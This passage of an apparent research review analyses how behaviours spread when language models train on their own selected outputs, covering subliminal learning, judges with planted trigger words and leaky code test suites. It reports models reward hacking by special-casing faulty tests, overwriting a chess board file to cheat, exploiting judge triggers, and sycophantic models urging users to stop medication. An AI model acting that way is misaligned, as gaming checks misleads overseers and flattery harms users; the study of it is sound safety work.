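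Wei and colleagues tested this kind of targeting on images. They wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output while users initially preferred planes. When half the training data was drawn evenly from all ten classes, the four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. A reference set designed around those four classes kept each of them above 8% while making up only a third of the training data. It cost about 7% more because the researchers assigned higher prices to the rarer classes. Targeting requires knowing in advance which behaviour needs protection.

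Work that people publish today may contain model output, which lowers the effective human share. Suppose developers aim for 20% human data, but a quarter of it is code that people accepted from the same assistant, and those people prefer handlers as much as the judge does. The true share is then 15%. With h at 2%, the habit settles at 18% instead of 7.4%. Output from a competitor's model isn't a safe substitute either, since that model may have the same habit or may train on the assistant's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that two models training on each other's outputs still settle at a single stable point if both use enough real data. But they assume the real data stay fixed, which would not be true if the web filled up with the models' own work.

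Human data needs to be fresh for the same reason it needs coverage. In a product, h and the requests change, and last year's human code may contain nothing about a library that users now ask about every day. If h and the requests stayed the same, the formula would not require new examples, and Bertrand and colleagues show that a fixed set of real data can be enough for stability.

Finally, the last stage of training has to include human data. Suppose a round trains first on equal parts human data and accepted traces, then on accepted traces alone, and the second stage moves the habit's rate 80% of the way to its rate in the accepted traces. The human data then account for half of the remaining 20%, so their effective share falls from 50% to 10%. With R at 1.2 and h at 2%, the habit settles at 43% instead of 2.5%.

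Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training after the main training run, and suggest limiting that stage. In their DPO experiments, traits did not grow when every cycle restarted from the original model. Restarting and then training briefly resembles mixing in the original model's outputs, which Ferbach and colleagues also allow as reference data. But such data can only pull a habit towards its original rate. If the original model has the handler in 10% of its traces and R is 1.2, the habit settles at 16% when the original model's outputs get 30% of the weight. With the same weight on human data that has the handler at a rate of 2%, it settles at 3.6%.

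## Experiments in which models train on their own unselected outputs

When a model trains on its own outputs without a judge selecting among them, R is 1. A habit should then stay equally common, apart from chance, unless training or generation itself makes it more or less common. These experiments serve as a control because they measure how much a habit changes without selection.

### Early loops with images and text

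Taori and Hashimoto's 2022 paper, the source of the nurse-and-doctor example, also reports three experiments with the growing pool from their theorem. In each round, they trained a new model on the whole pool.

In the first loop, a model labelled small images in ten classes, and half of the images were dogs. The training pool started with 50,000 images and gained 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of images the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half of them. Accuracy improved because the pool had grown tenfold, so a team that watched only accuracy would have missed the rise in dog labels.

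In the second loop, the model described what people in photos were doing and whether they were male or female. For a group of activities in which 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models made 80% of the labels and 95% when they made half. Most of the shift therefore happened during the first model's ordinary training on human data. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions shifted toward "male".

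In the third loop, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences from the web. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the more likely candidates, while beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. After 13 rounds with 80% model-made completions, the results were:

| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
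|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5%, unchanged | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The number of quotation marks is a rough measure of repetitive text. Beam search made toxic completions, already a minority, rarer and repetition more common. Beam search introduces the same kind of learner bias as a low temperature, and it can remove a bad habit as easily as spread one. Training for five times as many passes over the data reduced the final number of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8, because a model that has nearly memorised its data reproduces the data's rates. The extra passes also made the model far worse at predicting new text.

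### Seven traits handed down by imitation

Roe and colleagues used larger models and added no human data after the start. They gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples:

- **Bliss:** a mystical, gushing tone.
- **Lucky:** superstitious optimism.
- **Hopelessness:** despair about its own advice.
- **Sycophancy:** praise for whatever the user plans.
- **Misanthropy:** contempt for human nature.
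- **Misalignment:** reckless financial advice.
- **NVIDIA bear:** pessimism about the chipmaker's shares.

Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers to 12 prompts per trait.

In the first set of experiments, the models answered users' questions about work, health and everyday decisions. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds. Smaller training sets gave erratic results. The lucky trait climbed almost to the maximum in a run with 24 seed examples and 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

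Chance could explain much of this. If we treat a trait as a yes-or-no habit that appears in 40% of answers, a sample of 30 answers typically shifts that rate by about 9 points per round. Over six rounds, these shifts typically add up to about 20 points, more than the 15 that count as amplification. With 1,000 answers, the typical shift is 1.5 points per round. The frequent decay in small runs also fits the theory of learners with a prior, because each fresh copy of the original model rarely shows the trait and a few dozen examples do little to change that.

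The second set of experiments used documents instead of answers, as a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on web text. The model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and wrote the rest. Across four models and three traits, 12 of 270 runs met the criterion for amplification: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for NVIDIA bear. The NVIDIA bear scores measured general caution, since a view about one company's shares was unlikely to last many rounds. In the clearest cases, a trait grew with 30 documents per round but stayed level or faded with 50.

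Roe and colleagues then tried to repeat some of the amplified runs from the question-answering experiments. When they kept the same seeded model but changed the random draws afterwards, 43 of 170 runs amplified again. When they also retrained the seeded model, only 1 of 170 did.

That second figure may understate how often amplification happens, because seeding was extremely sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough to pass a score of 5, 16 to pass 40, and 18 to pass 80. A retrained seed model therefore often had almost none of the trait for later rounds to amplify.

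Of the 43 successes, 36 came from the 60 attempts to amplify hopelessness, and seven came from the 110 attempts with other traits. Drift alone lowers a trait about as often as it raises it, so something else probably contributed to the increase in hopelessness. The amplified models ended up repeating phrases like "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and repetition may well reinforce itself when a model trains on its own outputs.

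Most other amplified runs also lost coherence. The lucky model that reached the top score mostly produced strings of lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this loss as a natural deterrent, since a company would notice a model that no longer makes sense. That is reassuring for some traits but not for sycophancy, because the amplified sycophantic models fell back on templates of praise yet stayed fluent while they encouraged users to stop taking medication or max out their credit cards.

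### Preference pairs bring selection back

The third set of experiments used DPO pairs in which the newest model's answer was always the preferred one and the original model's was always the rejected one. This is a form of selection even though nobody looked at the answers, because the pairing favours any trait that the newest model shows more often than the original.

Suppose the newest model shows a trait in 40% of answers and the original in 5%. In 100 pairs, 45 answers have the trait, and 40 of them are preferred. Of the 155 answers without it, 60 are preferred. The acceptance rates are 89% and 39%, so R is about 2.3. If the newest model's rate reaches 60%, R rises to 3.1. A trait that is equally common in both models has an R of 1, and one that has become rarer since the start has an R below 1. The rule "newest wins" therefore reinforces the changes that training has already made.

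The results were as follows:

| Training data | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | original model | mostly level or fading |
| Own documents | original model | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Own documents | latest model | no clear amplification |
| Preference pairs | original model | almost no amplification |
| Preference pairs | latest model | frequent amplification |

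When weights carried over between generations, the bliss and lucky traits grew strongly, in some runs to an extreme, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The models stayed more coherent than in the imitation experiments, although their sentences became very short. The lucky trait still grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original model.

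The document runs that continued from the latest model suggest that carrying weights over isn't enough by itself to amplify a trait. Selection alone isn't enough either, because the preference pairs also favoured the trait in the runs that restarted from the original model. Each of those runs trained only briefly, on 40 to 160 pairs in a single pass, with a peak learning rate one fifteenth of that in the imitation experiments. The next round then discarded the result and started again from the original model. With a constant learning rate and more pairs, a trait rose somewhat but stopped rising after the second round.

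The DPO runs differed from the others in having a selection rule with R above 1, and the trait grew where successive rounds could add up. These experiments therefore don't show that DPO amplifies habits while imitation preserves them. They leave open whether imitation would amplify the same traits under an equally strong selection rule.

### Traits that pass through a filter

In several experiments, a habit persisted after training even though every trace that showed it had been discarded. Discarding those traces makes the habit's acceptance rate zero, so R is zero, and one exact round of imitation should remove the habit.

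The best-known case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, had it write unrelated material such as number sequences, code or reasoning, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student model trained on the rest picked up the trait. They also trained a control student on material from a model without the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with new traits and models. Their teacher had a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) declaring its love for a particular animal, actor or politician. The student trained on 10,000 number sequences and then answered questions about its favourites. In the most striking case, students of Qwen2.5-7B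 named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control did. A filter is unreliable, but not every habit will necessarily get past it.

Training on number sequences can also transmit more practical behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess game that the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that the teacher tried to cheat in every game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for the control students.

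This student, however, trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which contain more information than the tokens the teacher chose. A normal trace doesn't include those probabilities. In another experiment, a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on the text of those answers improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. So ordinary traces can be enough to pass on at least some abilities.

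### An owl preference over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning over ten generations, whereas most work stops after one student. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short answers that named the owl as a choice of animal. Each copy then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the filtered sequences and wrote 30,000 more for the next generation.

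To measure the preference, Vo and colleagues asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted answers that mentioned owls. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers, and the three teachers always did. Here are the combined results for the three chains:

| Generation | Answers mentioning owls |
|---|---|
| 0 (teachers) | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 21.1% |

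The rate dropped most at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation kept about 86% of the previous generation's rate at first and about 93% later. Ten generations aren't enough to tell whether the preference eventually disappears or settles at a low level.

Vo and colleagues also measured the preference inside the model. Training on owl text shifts a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, in a particular direction. They estimated this direction from the teachers of the other two chains and measured how far each student had moved along it. Tenth-generation students still had 56–58% of their teacher's shift, although they mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

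The gap was even wider when the researchers replaced the system prompt used in training with an empty one. The tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the internal shift still appeared on every question. The teachers mentioned owls in 75–87% of answers under the same empty prompt, so the keyword search was working.

Vo and colleagues also added the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the original model's activations as it wrote. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even with the empty prompt. This shows that the added difference can produce the habit, but not that students normally depend on it. Still, the result means that a habit's absence from one behavioural test is weak evidence that training has removed it.

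The measured decay rates apply only to these three chains, because the researchers chose two of the teachers based on how many of their sequences passed the filter. Eight teachers all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their sequences that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A teacher that mostly wrote words when asked for numbers left its student few sequences to train on, and its chain died out.

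Another limit is that the owl chains, like Kongsilp's loop, trained only adapters. Vo and colleagues note that the effect vanished in Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) when training could change all of the model's weights. The teacher and student also usually need to share a starting model, which they automatically do when a company trains a model on its own traces.

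### Honest code that teaches cheating

A 2025 experiment by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, described in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, is a closer match to the coding assistant. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

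The researchers first added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They then used a language model as a judge to keep only honest solutions, and checked the data by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. They trained the model in two ways on the remaining 146 examples.

The researchers compared two versions of the training examples that contained the same honest answers. Hacking fell when the examples included the original system prompt, as one would expect from imitating honest work. But when the researchers removed the encouragement to hack from the examples, hacking rose above the untrained model's level on new problems of the same kind.

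The answers included the model's reasoning, but the filter had checked only the final code. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the faulty test before writing the correct function. Training on these answers without the prompt that had provoked such reasoning taught the model to reason that way by default.

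Results with other models support this explanation. Training on the same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. For those two, the honest endings presumably mattered more than the extra thoughts about tests. In every model, removing the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. ariana_azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal, because some of it appeared in models other than the one that generated the data.

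They also report that this training on honest code produced nearly as much hacking as normal training on only hacks. A commenter objected that the comparison is misleading, which seems right, because the "normal" training kept the encouraging prompt. The model could therefore learn to hack when told to without learning to do it unasked. Training on the code without the reasoning would be a better test, and ariana_azarbal agreed that it would be valuable.

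### What the filter failed to measure

The odds rule gives the habit's rate among accepted traces, which was zero or very close to it in these experiments. The assumption that the next model would reproduce that rate was wrong, because some of the habit came back. In Price's equation, the selection term describes the removal of the visible habit, and the transmission term describes its partial return.

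For the honest code, a better measurement would probably have given the right warning. If we define the habit as "states an intention to pass the tests", it appears in 32% of the accepted traces. We should compare this with how often the model states such an intention under the plain prompt, which is the one it trains with. If the plain rate is lower, as seems likely, training on these traces should raise it. A product could have the same problem if it records traces under one system prompt and trains on them under another.

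The number sequences are harder because no single sequence visibly shows a love of owls, though it may be measurable across many of them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to write first. The resulting data kept 40–92% of the transfer. Much of the trait's signal was therefore in how often the teacher used each number, which a trace-by-trace filter can't detect.

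Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that the two sets weren't meaningfully separable. That may be true of single sequences, but if the test included 10,000 sequences of each kind, 0.53 would be about seven standard errors above chance. A difference too small to classify single sequences reliably can still be real across the whole set that the student trains on.

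The acceptance ratio therefore works for habits that a trace either shows or doesn't, but it can't rule out a tendency spread thinly over thousands of traces. To detect such a tendency, developers would need to train a small control model on comparable data from a model without the habit and compare the two models' behaviour.

Hidden transmission still seems unlikely to cause amplification. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers, and the owl preference weakened over the generations. If the teacher is the current model, hidden transmission would usually slow a habit's decay without reversing it. The teachers also had extreme traits, such as mentioning owls in every answer or trying to cheat in every game. An assistant that hides errors in 10% of its traces would presumably leave a weaker signal.

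Even if a team discards every trace that contains an error-hiding handler, the next model will probably still write some, especially if training continues from the latest weights.

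## Experiments with judges that make systematic mistakes

If a judge is too lenient towards a habit, the habit should spread. To test this, researchers need to know which of the judge's verdicts are wrong, and in a real product they usually don't. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves by altering a program that marks arithmetic perfectly so that it made one chosen kind of mistake.

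The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two base models (models without chat training), Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started with roughly 20% of their answers correct. In each training step the model answered 64 new sums four times each, and a close relative of GRPO made accepted answers more likely. Training lasted 500 steps, so a model saw 32,000 sums, each of them once. Egashira and colleagues then gave it 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each:

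| The judge's error | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
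| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic rejections mostly caused delay, meaning that the model learned more slowly but ended up scoring close to one trained with a perfect judge. "Delay" understates the effect on OLMo, which finished 13.5 points behind when the judge rejected half of its correct answers at random. More training might not close such gaps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the marking of school maths problems, and small Qwen models stayed behind even with many more attempts per problem.

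The delay is in the model's accuracy, and a habit can change completely during it. In one experiment the judge rejected every answer in English, so the acceptance ratio for English was zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the judge accepted near misses, by about step 50 almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. All four answers to a sum then got the same score, so the group-relative method had nothing to learn from and accuracy stalled. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made strictly fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided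 judge pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. The two-sided judge favours neither direction.

The experiments with the trigger words "Certainly" and "python" show that a judge's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training turns out. At the start, such a judge accepts every correct answer and very few wrong ones, so its J is close to 1. Rad and colleagues showed that wrong answers die out when J is positive and the judge's errors are random. But with "python" as the trigger, over 99% of Qwen's answers ended up wrong.

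### What a trigger word brings with it

The judge applied the same rule to both words, but they had different effects on the rest of the answer. The model that used "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum properly. The model that used "python" wrote Python-like code and made up the output, so once that style had spread, training no longer gave it practice at arithmetic.

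To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They mark each answer with the perfect judge and adjust the scores as GRPO does. The conditional advantage is the average adjusted score of the n answers that contain the trigger:

C = (1/n) × Σ A*(yᵢ)

The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same sums. As a rough guide, if every sum has a 20% success rate, the standard deviation is 0.4. A conditional advantage of −0.13 then means that about 15% of answers with the trigger are right, and 0.27 means about 31%.

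They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Here are four of them:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
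| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of sound working ("add 740.756 to the result"). They spread, and accuracy stalled because the judge accepted everything. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, had a negative conditional advantage, and the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer. It faded, and the model learned about as well as with a perfect judge.

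Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but this product doesn't predict the final accuracies. The phrase with the highest product finished 21 points behind "let me verify", whose product is negative. Because the adjusted scores average zero, the product equals the covariance between the trigger and the true score, which is the direction and strength with which honest marking would push the trigger. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, and the four cases support this approach. Frequency helps determine whether the trigger spreads, and if it does, conditional advantage largely determines what happens to accuracy.

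### Translating the triggers into R and p

The initial frequency is p. The judge accepts every answer with the trigger and, at the start, about 20% of the others, so R is about 5 for any trigger that always works. Conditional advantage doesn't affect R, because the judge accepts answers with the trigger whether or not they are right.

Under the odds rule, all these phrases should have spread. An exact round of imitation would raise "let me verify" from 5.9% to about 24%. Under reinforcement learning it became rarer, so the rule fails here. One possible reason is that GRPO reinforces rare things slowly. The equation for wrong answers under GRPO contains the factor p²(1 − p)². If the same factor applies to phrases, one at 12.8% starts spreading about four times as fast as one at 5.9%. Meanwhile, the model is learning the style of its correct answers, which rarely includes "let me verify". This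 would explain the decline, but nobody has tested it.

R does better at explaining what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the triggers unreliable. They had the judge wrongly accept answers with the trigger only 80% or 50% of the time. Suppose that answers with "python" are never right, so that the judge accepts them only by mistake:

| Trigger works | R when 20% of other answers are right | R when 90% are right |
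|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 1.1 |
| 80% of the time | 4 | 0.89 |
| 50% of the time | 2.5 | 0.56 |

A trigger that always works keeps R above 1 until the other answers are all correct, and by then the model may have stopped producing them. If the trigger works 80% of the time, honest answers become more likely to pass the judge once more than 80% of them are correct. Qwen's run seems to fit this pattern, as it began to collapse but recovered to a middling level after about step 100. With a 50% trigger, honest answers gain the advantage much earlier. The models didn't exploit that trigger at all and learned almost as fast as with a perfect judge.

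The 50% result reflects a fall in R. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on which answers are actually correct, and the trigger's reliability doesn't change that.

"Certainly" is different because it can accompany correct answers. If answers with and without it are equally likely to be right, R stays above 1 even when the trigger is unreliable. An unreliable trigger also means the judge rejects some of the wrong answers that open with "Certainly", so the model can keep learning arithmetic while the word spreads. Accuracy did improve as the trigger became less reliable.

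Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect judge for some of the steps. One step in ten was enough to turn the "Certainly" plateau into a delay, whereas "python" required every second step. In most cases the trigger still spread to nearly all wrong answers. A perfect arithmetic judge accepts a correct answer even if it begins with "Certainly", so it restores accuracy without removing the habit.

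A trigger also has to be something the model is reasonably likely to produce. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already had chat training, never wrote "python" during training, so p was zero and the flaw had no effect. The same model collapsed at most settings of the near-miss rule, because it could easily produce answers that were nearly right. In another test, the judge accepted any answer within a certain length range. Models found this hard to exploit unless the range was close to their usual answer length.

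The order of the main results held up across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. All of these experiments used sums and mistakes that the researchers invented, and the flaws of real judges are less tidy.

### A test suite with natural gaps

The tests that developers use to mark code have unintended gaps. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, while an extended version called MBPP+ has about a hundred. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the judge (the "leaky" arm) and another with only the extra tests (the "hardened" arm). Both arms otherwise used the same setup, with 250 training tasks, GRPO with eight answers per group, 400 steps and five random seeds. The main model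 was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the measurements and criteria before seeing the results. This matters in a study with so many possible comparisons.

The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the hardened arm. When both were graded with the extra tests on 292 tasks neither had trained on, the hardened arm scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap to count as harmless. So the leaky tests inflated the training score but did little measurable harm to the model.

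That conclusion comes from an experiment in which neither arm learned much, so a bad judge had little learning to spoil. Both arms improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval+, a second set of coding tasks. A gap of 1.5 points would have been more than half of the gain.

Zhang also tracked *false positives*, answers that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. For Qwen, they made up 14.5% of accepted answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek's model.

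Some false positives are not real bugs, because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang went through all 2,821 of Qwen's false positives and concluded that 47.6% contained wrong code. The rest included correct code rejected by a faulty test, invalid test inputs and timeouts. The first version of the rules had put the figure at 69%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. The figures for the other two models were 45% and 63%, though the 63% came from the least thorough check.

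### Were the bugs there before training?

Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per task from each untrained model and calculated each task's *leakiness*: of the answers that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra ones. This audit takes little compute, and it predicted which tasks would have more false positives in training. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek's model and 0.70 for Llama. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in exactly the same order.) On the tasks that the audit flagged for Qwen, 46% of accepted answers were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

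Sixteen answers is a small sample, and the audit missed some leaky tasks. If the untrained model passes a hard task only once, that single answer gives very little evidence about the tests.

Zhang then looked at 11 errors that kept recurring in training and sampled new answers from the untrained models. For nine of the errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. The wrong programs also didn't converge on one trick, since all 55 faulty programs for the largest recurring error were different. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected mistakes the models were already making rather than teaching them new ones.

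But selection could still make old mistakes more frequent. Suppose that on one task 30% of answers are correct, 10% have a bug that the tests miss and 60% fail. The judge accepts the first two kinds. If the model then learns to imitate the accepted answers exactly, 75% of its answers will be correct and 25% will have the bug. The bug's share of accepted answers stays at 25%, but its share of all answers rises from 10% to 25%. A flat share of accepted answers therefore shows only that the ratio of buggy to correct answers is constant, and the bug's share of all answers can still rise. In Llama's longer runs, that share did rise a little by one of two estimates, mostly early on, when the pass rate was also rising.

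### Why one flaw spread and the other didn't

Both studies used small models, several hundred steps of similar training, and judges that accepted wrong answers. Neither tested why their results differed, so any explanation is an interpretation, but two features stand out.

 

A trigger word is enough to get an answer accepted on any sum, even an answer that would otherwise have failed. Each acceptance makes the model more likely to use the word on all the other sums, so the small increases add up over 500 steps. A bug that MBPP's tests miss is rewarded only on the task whose tests have the gap, and another task's tests may catch the same careless pattern. Where a correct answer is available, the bug earns the same reward (its acceptance ratio among passing answers is 1), so training does not favor it over the correct answer.

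Training also had few chances to amplify the bugs. Qwen's 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of its answers in the leaky arm, which implies about 32,000 answers. Over five runs and 250 tasks, that is about 26 answers per task in each run, or three groups of eight. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted answers, all the accepted ones were false positives, so training reinforced only wrong code. But this could happen at most three times per task in each run, so the effect couldn't build up very far.

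This interpretation would be easy to test. If it is right, training hundreds of times on a few leaky tasks should spread their particular bugs, and a test suite with the same gap in every task should behave more like the arithmetic judge.

Zhang ran a preregistered extension to 800 steps with DeepSeek's model and Llama, using three seeds each, and found no growth. The result is convincing for DeepSeek's model at that length. For Llama, the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The extension used the same 250 tasks, and even with twice the steps, each task came up only about six times. Larger models and longer programs remain untested.

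The error-hiding handler carries over easily from task to task, as "Certainly" does. But selection doesn't favor it on most tasks, just as it doesn't favor a bug that the tests miss, because tests seldom reach the handler.

### Other judges, other triggers

Gupta and Joshi's review makes a similar distinction across 58 studies. They conclude that the most important factor is whether the trained model can find and reproduce an error, rather than how often the error occurs. In their most striking example, a language model serving as judge tended to approve answers containing a phrase that merely announces reasoning. Training against this judge turned 94% of the trained model's outputs into "Thought Process:".

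Whether a model finds such a weakness can depend on chance. In another study, five of ten otherwise similar runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the habit took hold within about 170 steps. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that mark against a list of criteria, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A run of 400 steps without trouble is therefore only moderate evidence that a model won't exploit its judge later.

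A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation when used in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that simple patterns, such as inserted empty characters or garbled text, easily fooled every judge that writes out its verdict, including those trained specifically for judging. Gupta and Joshi add that a model exploited one such judge during training, while a judge that only outputs a score held up.

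Using a stronger model to catch what the tests miss also has limits. In an exploratory part of the leaky-test study, Zhang had two large models read code without running it. GPT-5.6 would rate a correct program from the small models above a false positive about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would do so about 89% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged programs they had written themselves, the figures were only 62% and 64%. Swapping the two judges didn't help, so the problem is more likely that stronger models write bugs that are harder to see. A company whose current model both writes and judges the traces would face the same difficulty.

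The evidence behind the review is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family and most used maths problems. Several important results each come from a single run.

### From reinforcement learning to filtered imitation

Nearly all these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they apply fairly directly to products trained that way, such as Cursor's. Many other training loops imitate accepted traces instead. Selection pushes those models in the same direction, because imitating accepted traces also implicitly rewards acceptance.

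Reinforcement learning can amplify a trigger much faster than an imitation loop. It consults the judge on new answers at every step, so 500 steps give the model 500 chances to move further towards the trigger, while an imitation loop may do that once per release. Suppose "python" appears in 1% of answers, the judge always accepts those answers although they are always wrong, and 20% of the other answers are right. One round of exact imitation of the accepted answers raises "python" to 4.8%. It also removes every answer the judge would reject, so R drops to 1 and the trigger stops growing.

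Real training is never that exact. A model can pick up an opening phrase or a coding style from a few examples, while its arithmetic may hardly improve. If the success rate of the other answers stayed at 20%, the share of answers containing the trigger would rise from 4.8% to 20%, 56% and 86% over the next three rounds. The risk is therefore greatest when the trigger is much easier to learn than the task.

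Imitation may also spread triggers that reinforcement learning does not. "Let me verify" became less common under reinforcement learning, but a training set of accepted answers would have contained it about four times as often as the model's own output did. Even if a reinforcement learning run with a given judge spreads no triggers, using the same judge to filter training data still might.

The two methods can also work together. Gupta and Joshi describe models that first imitated another model's traces, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then went through reinforcement learning with a test program they could overwrite. Two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight learned to cheat, and their performance only stalled. These numbers are too small to show that imitation made cheating more likely, but the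 mechanism is plausible, since a few bad traces can raise p above zero and give later selection some cheating to amplify. Choosing the traces by true success instead of the flawed test removed the inherited cheating.

For a loop that filters code with a leaky test suite, the most useful result is probably Zhang's audit, which needs no training. About 15% of the answers that the leaky tests accepted fail stricter tests, and perhaps half of those have real bugs, so a model trained to imitate the accepted answers would be trained on these failures too. But repairing the tests for just the 18 worst of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

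## Experiments in which a model learns from users' reactions or validated traces

A user's reaction is a less direct check on a model's work than a test suite, even one with gaps, because the user may be reacting out of politeness or without having seen the result. Researchers have run training loops with very different ways of judging the work, from a program that accepts no wrong answers to simulated customers who thank an agent for work it didn't do.

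### A judge that accepts no failures

The most favourable results come from Corrêa and colleagues, who used VAL, a standard program for checking plans, as the judge. VAL accepts a plan only if it solves the task, so its false positive rate is zero. Their model, Qwen3 4B, attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes around a grid. The table shows how many tasks it solved, averaged over three runs.

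| | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
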